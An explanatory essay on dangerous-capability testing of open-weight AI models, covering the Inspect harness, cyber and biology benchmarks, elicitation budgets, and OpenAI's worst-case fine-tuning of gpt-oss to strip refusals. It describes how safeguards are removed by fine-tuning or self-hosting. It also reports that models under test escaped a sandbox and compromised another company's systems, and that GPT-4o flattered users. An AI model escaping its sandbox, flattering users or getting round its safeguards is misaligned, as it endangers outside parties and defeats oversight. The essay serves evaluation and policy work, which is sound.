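# Should Easy Dangerous-Capability Testing of Open-Weight AI Models Be Encouraged?

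## What these tests are and how easy they have become

Dangerous-capability testing means giving an AI model tasks related to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or answering questions about pathogens, and scoring how well it does. Developers test their own models this way, and several governments run institutes that also test them. Since 2024, free software has let anyone with a decent computer run many of these tests in an evening. Whether to welcome that depends a good deal on the kind of model being tested, and open-weight models are the difficult case.

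A language model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers of open-weight models publish this file so that anyone can download and alter it, while closed models stay on their developers' servers and users buy access. Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and they trail the best closed models by some months.

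Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. This makes testing more necessary for open-weight models, and it is also easier because outsiders can study the model as closely as they like.

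### Capability, refusal and uplift

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a model's skill as dangerous only if it removes or clearly eases an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment still leaves the user without centrifuges, whereas one that finds and exploits a software flaw may supply most of what an attacker lacked.

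Some safeguards against misuse are refusals trained into a model's weights. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, are run by the company hosting the model and are not included when someone downloads the weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70% of a set of harmless prompts when accessed through its developer, Moonshot, and 4% when another company hosted the official weights. Agarwal attributes the higher figure to Moonshot's filter, which returned blank answers. Anyone with the weights can run them without such a filter, and can weaken the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data.

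A tester can therefore put three separate questions to a model:

- What can it do? Capability tests set tasks with checkable answers. Cybench, for example, takes 39 challenges from cybersecurity competitions, and WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.
- What does it refuse to do? StrongREJECT measures how easily adversarial prompts get past a model's refusals, while XSTest also catches models that turn down harmless requests.
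- How much does it help a person? An uplift trial gives people a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, and compares those who have the model with those who do not.

A test of what a model can do may give a different answer from a test of whether it will refuse. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed Kimi K3 together with its British counterpart. In the capability test, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. The two institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an open-weight model, this refusal result deserves less weight because a determined user can remove the safeguards.

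Uplift is the question closest to actual harm and the most expensive to settle. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Uplift studies can't be run with a single command, because they need volunteers, a comparison group and sometimes a laboratory.

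*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for testing misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) and human uplift trials. Automated assessments are repeatable and broad, but they are poor at capturing the back-and-forth of real misuse. Only they have become cheap and easy, so "easy testing" in practice means automated tests of capability and refusal.

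The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools, then records and scores what it does. The same weights can score quite differently under two harnesses. Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, better tools, more computing power or further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by the model as released. A default run of a ready-made test falls well short of that standard.

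### What one command does

The best-known free harness is Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with the company Meridian Labs. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, divides a test into three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces the answers (anything from a single reply to an agent that uses tools over many turns) and a scorer that marks them. Inspect offers over 200 ready-made evaluations, most of them on ordinary subjects such as coding, mathematics and reading. The dangerous-capability tests are mostly in the cybersecurity and safeguards sections of the catalogue, UK AISI's *Evals*.

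Many of the ready-made tests are in a companion library, Inspect Evals, which the London non-profit Generality Labs maintains. Tests in which a model acts as an agent used to take a long time to set up. Inspect's creator, Allaire, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the library lets users run them "with a single command".

One example is a suite of 13 hacking exercises from Google DeepMind, documented in Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. In these capture-the-flag challenges, the player must find a secret string, called the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable machine and submit it to prove success. The exercises cover weaknesses in web applications, databases, Linux permissions and passwords.

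1. The tester installs the library with one line, and also installs Docker, a common free program that runs software in isolated containers.
2. The tester types one command, naming the suite and the model. The model can sit on a company's servers or on the tester's own machine.
3. The harness downloads ready-built images of an attacking machine and its victims and starts them in containers. These are the sandbox.
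4. The model receives the challenge and proposes a shell command. The harness runs the command inside the sandbox, returns the output, and the model tries again. If it gives up early, the harness sends a message urging it on. By default the exchange stops at 50 messages.
5. The harness repeats every challenge ten times, which makes 130 attempts in all.
6. A scorer compares each submitted flag with the real one and computes a simple accuracy.
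7. The harness writes a log of every attempt, which the tester can read in a browser.

Someone chose each default in that list, and a newcomer inherits all of those choices. Four of the challenges come with hints that point the model to short password lists, as in DeepMind's original study, but the tester can switch the hints off. DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A plain average over attempts would score a challenge solved only once at 10%. Neither method is wrong, but reporting "solved" gives a very different impression of the same ten transcripts than reporting "10%".

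### Money, skill and permission

A barrier to testing can be a matter of money, skill or permission, and the three have not fallen equally far.

The financial cost of testing has fallen the most, and the software is now free. The notes to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the library's 23 November release, recommend about 100 GB of free disk space. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of free memory, though some of DeepMind's need up to 32 GB. The remaining cost is running the model, which is usually priced per token (a fragment of a word). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the institute's own costs for runs of up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. It also gives the average cost of shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

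| Model | Weights | One 100-million-token attack run | Average cost per shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

UK AISI ran each model ten times on its main range. At the developers' advertised prices, ten full runs of this long attack simulation cost roughly $12 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $850 for either Claude model. UK AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so its actual bill may have differed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on the range, but DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, did not. The prices are the same for someone who wants the results for purposes other than defense.

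The skill required has also fallen, but unevenly. Running an existing test takes little more than the ability to follow instructions, and Inspect's makers now offer a plug-in that lets an AI coding assistant monitor the runs and read the logs. Building a new hacking test takes two configuration files plus the simulated machines, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. Serious work requires more than the harness. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, computers to host the models, and working practices that connect these parts. The institute published the playbook to lower this barrier too.

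The judgement needed to interpret the results is harder to package. Until 5 May 2026, the library's instructions for one of DeepMind's 13 challenges were to find a password hash (a scrambled form of a password), but the correct answer was the password itself. A tester who looked only at the score would have wrongly attributed some of the failures to the model, but one who read the transcripts might have noticed the mistake.

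Open and closed models differ most in whether testers need permission. Agarwal's audit used OpenAI models for comparison and grading, which included sending them WMDP's biology questions. In August 2026 OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use". No company can revoke a tester's access to a model when the tester holds the weights. But many people rent an open model instead of running it, and the host can block their questions. Moonshot's filter returned blanks for 93.1% of the WMDP questions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Testing the largest models without needing permission therefore partly depends on having money or finding a host that does not filter.

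### Who does the testing

An independent tester is anyone who tests a model without working for its developer, and the label covers people in very different positions.

Government institutes have the widest access. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and UK AISI tested closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange. Similar bodies in France, Singapore and the European Union belong to an international group that publishes shared advice, such as AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

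Specialist firms often write their own tests and keep them private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks, but the firm withholds the test items to keep them out of training data. Other companies test for a narrower purpose. *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive*, from the security firm Semgrep, reports how the model performed in the firm's own field. Among non-profits, METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Academics supply many of the public benchmarks. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the two governments used it on Kimi K3. Individuals and hobbyists also run tests. Agarwal's audit, published under the name Anzen Research two weeks after the weights came out, ran on Inspect and has public logs.

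UK AISI, METR and Agarwal all use the same free testing harness, so amateurs now have the same basic tool as professionals. Professionals still have an advantage in hardware, private tests, expert staff and cooperation from the model's developer.

### The choice

Governments, funders, tool makers and hosting platforms can take one of three attitudes to easy testing. They can promote it by paying for more ready-made tests, lending computing power and providing a place to publish outside results. They can tolerate it by leaving the existing tools alone and adding nothing. Or they can restrict it by withholding the most sensitive tests or checking who runs them. UK AISI promotes it, and gives its goal as "lowering the barriers" to creating cyber evaluations. When OpenAI revoked a tester's key, the effect was to restrict testing, whatever the company intended.

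The case for encouraging easy testing starts from the fact that the weights are already public. People who mean harm can try a model on the task they want done without a test suite, so scarce testing mainly leaves everyone else uninformed. Casper and colleagues also report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, which is too many for any institute to test. Even for Kimi K3, a major release, the two governments ran only a selective set of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Some developers also see the benefit. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists putting safety work "in many hands" as an advantage of open models, but acknowledges that release is irreversible.

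One argument against encouraging these tests is that attackers can use them too. A scored set of attack tasks can show an attacker which cheap model to download, and then whether each adjustment made it better at attacking. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that reports on biology tests may raise awareness of how to misuse AI and so increase the risk they are meant to measure. Careless testing also tends to produce low scores, which somebody may quote as evidence of safety. Testing a capable model in a badly built sandbox is also dangerous, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when models under test broke out and compromised another company's systems.

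Open-weight models remain available even when tests are restricted, so withholding a test protects people only if the test or its published result gives an attacker something that the weights alone do not. A multiple-choice quiz probably gives very little, but a realistic attack range or a detailed account of which elicitation methods worked could give much more.

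## Choosing the tests: public, restricted and realistic ones

For outside testers, the choice of test depends heavily on which ones they can get. In cybersecurity, several of the hardest tests are free to download. In biology, anyone can run a multiple-choice quiz, but the owners of the more demanding tests keep all or part of them private.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) separates biology tests of a model's knowledge from applied tests, which give the model research tasks. Cybersecurity capability tests divide the same way, and the applied ones now range from crashing a single program to taking over a simulated company network.

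### Quizzes and known bugs

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard knowledge test. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, plus a cybersecurity part. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the biology questions as covering pathogens, biotechnology and biological systems, all areas where the same knowledge can serve research or harm. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Since the model needs no tools or sandbox, this is about the easiest dangerous-capability test to run. It's also the furthest from real harm, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than doing the work.

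*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a cybersecurity test built from 1,507 old flaws in 188 open-source projects, including widely used software such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. In the main version of the test, the model receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before it was repaired, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The scorer runs that input on the program as it was before and after the repair, and the model succeeds if only the unrepaired version crashes.

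Testers can make CyberGym harder by removing the description, or easier by adding the crash report and the repair. A full run cost about $3,000 in 2025, so Wang and colleagues also provide a random subset of 300 tasks, which would cost about $600 at the same rate. The test covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs.

Running CyberGym can also uncover flaws that nobody knew about. Wang and colleagues found nine by checking inputs that still crashed the repaired programs, and another 25 by sending agents to look for new flaws. They reported all 34 to the software's maintainers and held back the crashing inputs until a patch appeared or 90 days had passed. A hobbyist who runs the same test could end up with an input that triggers an unpatched flaw in popular software, and might not realise it.

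### How ExploitBench scores an attack

A crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually needs much more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to controlling the program. It uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all reported in 2024 or later. The engine runs with its normal defenses on, including one that confines a web page's data to an isolated area of memory. The benchmark splits the route to a full attack into 16 steps, called flags, and groups them into five tiers.

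| Tier | Flags | What the model has managed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (lowest) | 2 | Its input reaches the faulty code |
| 4 | 3 | The input triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | It can control memory inside the walled-off area |
| 2 | 5 | It can find and control memory outside that area |
| 1 (highest) | 2 | It can decide what the program does next |

The scoring works as follows:

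1. The harness starts a container with the vulnerable engine, its source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model does not receive a working attack.
2. The model has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of money or time so that expensive or slow models are not at a disadvantage.
3. The model can submit a file for grading whenever it likes. The grader runs the file on a clean copy of the engine, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy.
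4. For the two lowest tiers, the grader checks whether the file reaches the faulty lines and whether the vulnerable engine misbehaves where the repaired one does not.
5. For the higher tiers, the grader sets a challenge that the model can't pass by bluffing. It might put a random number somewhere in memory, for instance, and check whether the submission can retrieve it.
6. The grader repeats the challenge three times with new random values, and awards the flag only if the submission succeeds every time.
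7. The model learns which flags it has earned and keeps them for the rest of the run. Each flaw gets three runs, and Lee and Brumley combine the flags from all three.

No person or language model has to judge the result. ExploitGym, a larger test with 898 flaws, does use a language model to judge whether the attack exploited the intended flaw or an easier one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

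Reports can still summarize results on the 16 flags with quite different headline figures. Lee and Brumley count how many of the 41 flaws a model took to each tier, whereas CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the percentage of all flags captured, which was 21.4% for that model. Almost every model earns the two lowest flags, which make up 12.5% of the total where all 16 apply, so a score of about 20% doesn't mean that a model can complete a fifth of the attacks. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of runs that reach tier 2 or better, because several public models reach tier 3 and get no further.

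All the code and containers for ExploitBench are free, but running the whole test takes storage and money. Each container is roughly 80 GB, so all 41 could fill more than 3 TB. One run on one flaw cost an average of $6.49 with the open-weight model GLM 5.1, so three runs on every flaw would cost about $800. With MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model, the same set would cost about $95.

### Simulated networks

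Real intruders also have to move from one machine to the next, which single-program tests leave out. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Ghanem explains that public capture-the-flag puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included defensive monitoring. UK AISI therefore began building its own networks.

Its best-known range is The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack on which Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which means exploring the network, stealing passwords and working through several machines. The institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones, so a model that fails to reach the database still gets credit for how far it went.

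The range is realistic in length but lacks defenders. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that nobody monitors the network and that the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the result does not show how well it would do against a well-defended one.

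UK AISI publishes an outline of the range and its scores, and outsiders have started to build open equivalents. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, plus 15 real web applications, and cites the lack of open ranges as the reason for building them. *RangeFactory* (2026) has used AI agents to assemble 1,148 networks automatically. Its creators release the attack guides, working attack code and full transcripts separately from the test, and only for research under controlled terms, so anyone who can run the test can measure a model without receiving the solutions.

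### Biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tests more practical knowledge than WMDP. Its questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. They are hard even for specialists, as virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

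In ABC-Bench, the model has to do a job instead of answering questions. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, give it software tools and three tasks:

- divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can order and join together
- program a laboratory robot to join DNA pieces
- disguise a sequence so that the safety checks run by DNA suppliers fail to recognise it.

A program marks the results and gives partial credit. For the robot task, it checks that the script runs and uses the right ingredients, volumes and incubation. Liu and colleagues also tried this task on a real robot. A person passed error messages back to the model until its script ran, and the DNA came out correctly in all three attempts. For comparison, biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coding format may have held these experts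 back, since biologists would normally use a design tool or work by hand.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones. It has 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 that conceal a hazard. In one of the 46, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. The scorer records whether the model itself refused or the provider's filter blocked the request first. This distinction matters most for open-weight models, but all 16 set-ups tested in the paper used closed ones.

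### Who can get what

| Test | What it measures | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | All the questions |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | The full test, or a 300-task subset |
| ExploitBench | Building an attack from a known flaw | All code and containers |
| The Last Ones | Attacking a company network | An outline and UK AISI's scores |
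| ABC-Bench | Practical biology with software tools | The instructions for two of the three tasks |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Spotting hidden biological hazards | Two of the 107 tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing failed virology experiments | Nothing by default, as Meta lists it as private |

The two public tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal are a matched pair, one about making a toxin and one about designing an antitoxin. They are enough to show how the test works but far too few to measure a model. Liu and colleagues withhold ABC-Bench's task about evading safety checks for safety reasons, so outsiders can't run the task that is still hard for the best models. The highest score on it was 78%, while at least one model had a perfect score on each of the other two.

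SecureBio's newer refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts. Marshall and colleagues plan to make them available to AI developers for testing models before release. SecureBio also runs a public tracker that shows how often leading models refuse, so outsiders can at least see some results.

The gap between the two fields affects governments' published results too. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's cyber ability with two public tests, ExploitBench and a set of 285 hacking puzzles. Its only test devoted to hazardous biology was a private set of sensitive questions, and CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. Readers can repeat the cyber tests themselves, but the report doesn't show how much dangerous biology the model knows.

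### When a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when so many models score near the top that the remaining differences mean little. WMDP's biology questions are largely saturated. In Meta's report, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%, a difference of about one question in 1,273. The two models were 13 points apart on the virology test.

| Open-weight model | WMDP biology | Virology test | BioLP-Bench |
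|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Even Code World Model, a fairly small model that Meta built for programming, answered 78% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. None of these four is among the best open-weight models of late 2026, so a high score from a newer model would be unsurprising. A low score could still be informative, because developers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model often use WMDP to check whether they have succeeded.

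The virology results are also somewhat uncertain, because Meta used only the 101 questions without images, which leaves a margin of error of about eight points for the leading model. Unlike WMDP, though, the test still separates gpt-oss-120b from Llama 4 Maverick.

BioLP-Bench, in the last column, is an exception to the general pattern because it is both public and difficult. Models have to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure. But the procedures are common ones, such as DNA sequencing, so a good score is better evidence of general laboratory competence than of any particular danger. Another model has to grade the answers, which makes the scoring less certain than checking multiple-choice answers against a key.

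Cybersecurity tests saturate too. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two closed models from spring 2026 completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's suite of narrower exercises. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate how long a task a model can handle. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, so UK AISI is building harder ranges with active defenses. The existing ranges should stay useful longer for testing open-weight models, which are some months behind.

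People can replace a worn-out cyber test fairly quickly. Cheng and colleagues found that no public test of attack-building was hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but by late May both ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available. Programmers find and fix new flaws all the time, and each fix gives a test-maker a task with a built-in way to check the answer. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym, draws its tasks from OSS-Fuzz so that newer flaws can be added. Biology has no comparable supply of new tasks. Fourteen experts wrote BioSecBench-Refusal's 107 tasks, and 15 wrote BioTIER's prompts, each of which then went through three rounds of review. Because the questions take so much work to write, their owners have good reason not to publish them where models might train on them.

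### Lending the restricted tests

As a compromise, owners could lend private tests to people they have vetted. Vetting can be quick. WMDP's questions are public, but researchers must request a related collection of biology papers used to test ways of making a model forget hazardous knowledge. The CAIS & SecureBio request form asks for a name, an email address, any affiliations and a list of collaborators, and forbids sharing the papers with anyone else without permission. People without an affiliation can write "N/A", and applicants who hear nothing within 24 hours should send an email. A hobbyist could plausibly get through this, but so could someone who lied. Stricter checks would take longer and favour people at well-known institutions.

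Lending a test is less helpful to people who read the results. Any user of a public test can notice a bad question, such as the faulty password challenge in DeepMind's suite, but only borrowers can notice one in a private test, and the terms of the loan may prevent them from showing it to anyone.

Withholding a test also makes it harder to check comparisons between models and people. In ABC-Bench, the human experts worked from an older version of the instructions, which gave more hints about the biology than the models' version did. Liu and colleagues printed both versions for the two public tasks, so readers can judge how much the difference matters there, but not for the withheld task.

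Open-weight models make lending a test safer in one respect: a borrower who runs the model on their own computer never has to send the questions to an AI company. Often the test's owner doesn't need to lend it at all. The owner can download the model, run the test privately and publish a score, much as Gray Swan does with its private tests. But readers then have to trust the owner's methods, and the owner decides which models to test. Owner-run testing may work for a few dozen major releases a year, but probably not for the thousands of altered versions that users upload.

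A biology test can also be made safe without keeping it secret. Meta worked with outside experts to write questions about low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, and the four models in the table scored between 44% and 51% on the 400 questions about laboratory procedures. Meta keeps this test private too, but the approach could produce harder public tests with less dangerous content. ABC-Bench's robot task is already close to such a test. Its published instructions describe a routine laboratory procedure, and the two open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested scored only 57% and 73%.

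## Drawing out what the model can really do

The two open-weight models' scores on ABC-Bench's robot task came from one set of tools and instructions, and better elicitation might raise them. A score therefore shows the least a model can do, provided that the model didn't cheat and the marking was sound. A low score may only mean that the tester stopped trying to improve it too early.

When a test brings out less than a model can do, evaluators call it under-elicitation. The mistake is more serious with open-weight models because the developer can't correct it after release.

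The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets elicitation requirements for developers who sign it, but not for hobbyists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), those developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. Examples include extra computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

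### How the set-up changes the score

The simplest way to raise a score is to give the model more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software can fail nine times and keep going, but an attacker inside a live network often can't, because each failure may set off an alarm. The right number of attempts therefore depends on which attacker the tester has in mind.

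The tools around a model also affect what it can do. In Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), a system of specialised agents that analyse code, build attacks and check each other's work solved 84.8% of CyberGym's tasks using GLM-5.2. The same system had scored 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, so the surrounding system, or the limits of the test, probably mattered more than the choice between these two models.

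eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives two more examples. Semgrep tested how well AI systems find one kind of web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. On a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Two set-ups of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and Claude Opus solved 35 with its own harness. Neither result is a clean comparison of models, because the tools differed as well.

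### GLM-5.2 with a small budget and a large one

The AI safety non-profit SaferAI measured how the computing budget affects GLM-5.2's performance. It used the model through the public interface, without help from its developer, Z.ai. It gave the model 101 hard tasks and varied how many tokens could be used on them, from 2 million to 50 million. It compared GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5.

| Token budget | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
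|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 36.6% (37 tasks) | 55.4% (56 tasks) |
| 50 million | 76.2% (77 tasks) | 88.1% (89 tasks) |

GLM-5.2 failed 64 tasks with the small budget, but it could solve at least 40 of them, since it solved 77 tasks with the large budget. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would have reported less than half of the tasks the model could solve, even if they ran the test correctly.

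The budget also affects how the two models compare. GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to 12 with the large budget, but GPT-5.5 had little left to gain, so the smaller gap doesn't show that GLM-5.2 catches up when it has more time. With the large budget, GLM-5.2 still left 24 tasks unsolved, twice as many as GPT-5.5. Anyone who compared GLM-5.2's large-budget score with GPT-5.5's small-budget score would rank the models in the wrong order.

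Many outsiders can afford larger token budgets, though the cost isn't trivial. At the price UK AISI gives for GLM-5.2, about $46 per 100 million tokens, an attempt that used 50 million tokens would cost about $23, compared with less than $1 for one that used 2 million. Using all 50 million tokens on each of the 101 tasks would cost about $2,300, compared with about $93 at 2 million. The actual cost would be lower because attempts end early when the task is solved.

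UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrower exercises is sensible for tracking progress, but a similar limit would be a poor choice for estimating the worst an attacker could do.

Refusals can lower a score just as a small budget can. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (work that could serve either research or harm). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. That incomplete result doesn't measure Claude's capability, and a harness that counted each refusal as a failure would make Claude look weak.

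Official testers, unlike most outsiders, can avoid this problem. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), UK AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both models got through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

The open weights give outsiders more freedom than SaferAI used. The security firm Irregular ran the 750-billion-parameter model on hardware it controlled for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Self-hosting requires expensive machines, but it rules out errors caused by a host's filter and lets the tester alter the model. NIST, the US agency that CAISI belongs to, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with adversarial prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that this resistance doesn't stop people who host the model themselves.

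Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones have the same limits. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. An attacker's version of an open-weight model could be stronger than the version used in either estimate, and evaluators can find out how much stronger only by training one themselves.

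### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then tested the result. Until then, developers had mostly estimated the danger of an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's tests, points out that refusal rates only describe the version the developer releases.

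Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. They first made a version that almost never refused requests and found it kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions for each field.

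They compared the results with those of three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would add anything to what attackers already had. They also compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

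#### Biology

For biology, the model trained with a web browser on a mix of public and private material. The public part included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and BioLP-Bench, so two of the tests that outsiders rely on became training data. Anyone can train a model on public tests, and its later scores on those tests are then much less informative.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
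|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten know-how) | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory procedures) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that went wrong) | Clearly higher | Lower |
| Four tests run with SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | Similar on average |

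A model's refusals can make its test score misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. The trained model still scored below the expert baseline on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had built practice material for that skill.

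Most of the improvement in biology came from stopping the model from refusing and giving it the browser. Both steps are much cheaper than assembling specialist data and running a large training programme, so an outsider with a modest budget could probably find much of what OpenAI found, at least for a model of this type.

Extra computing time did not always help. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results. Repeating a question is unlikely to produce a fact the model doesn't know. In SaferAI's test, by contrast, a larger budget let the model do more work on each task.

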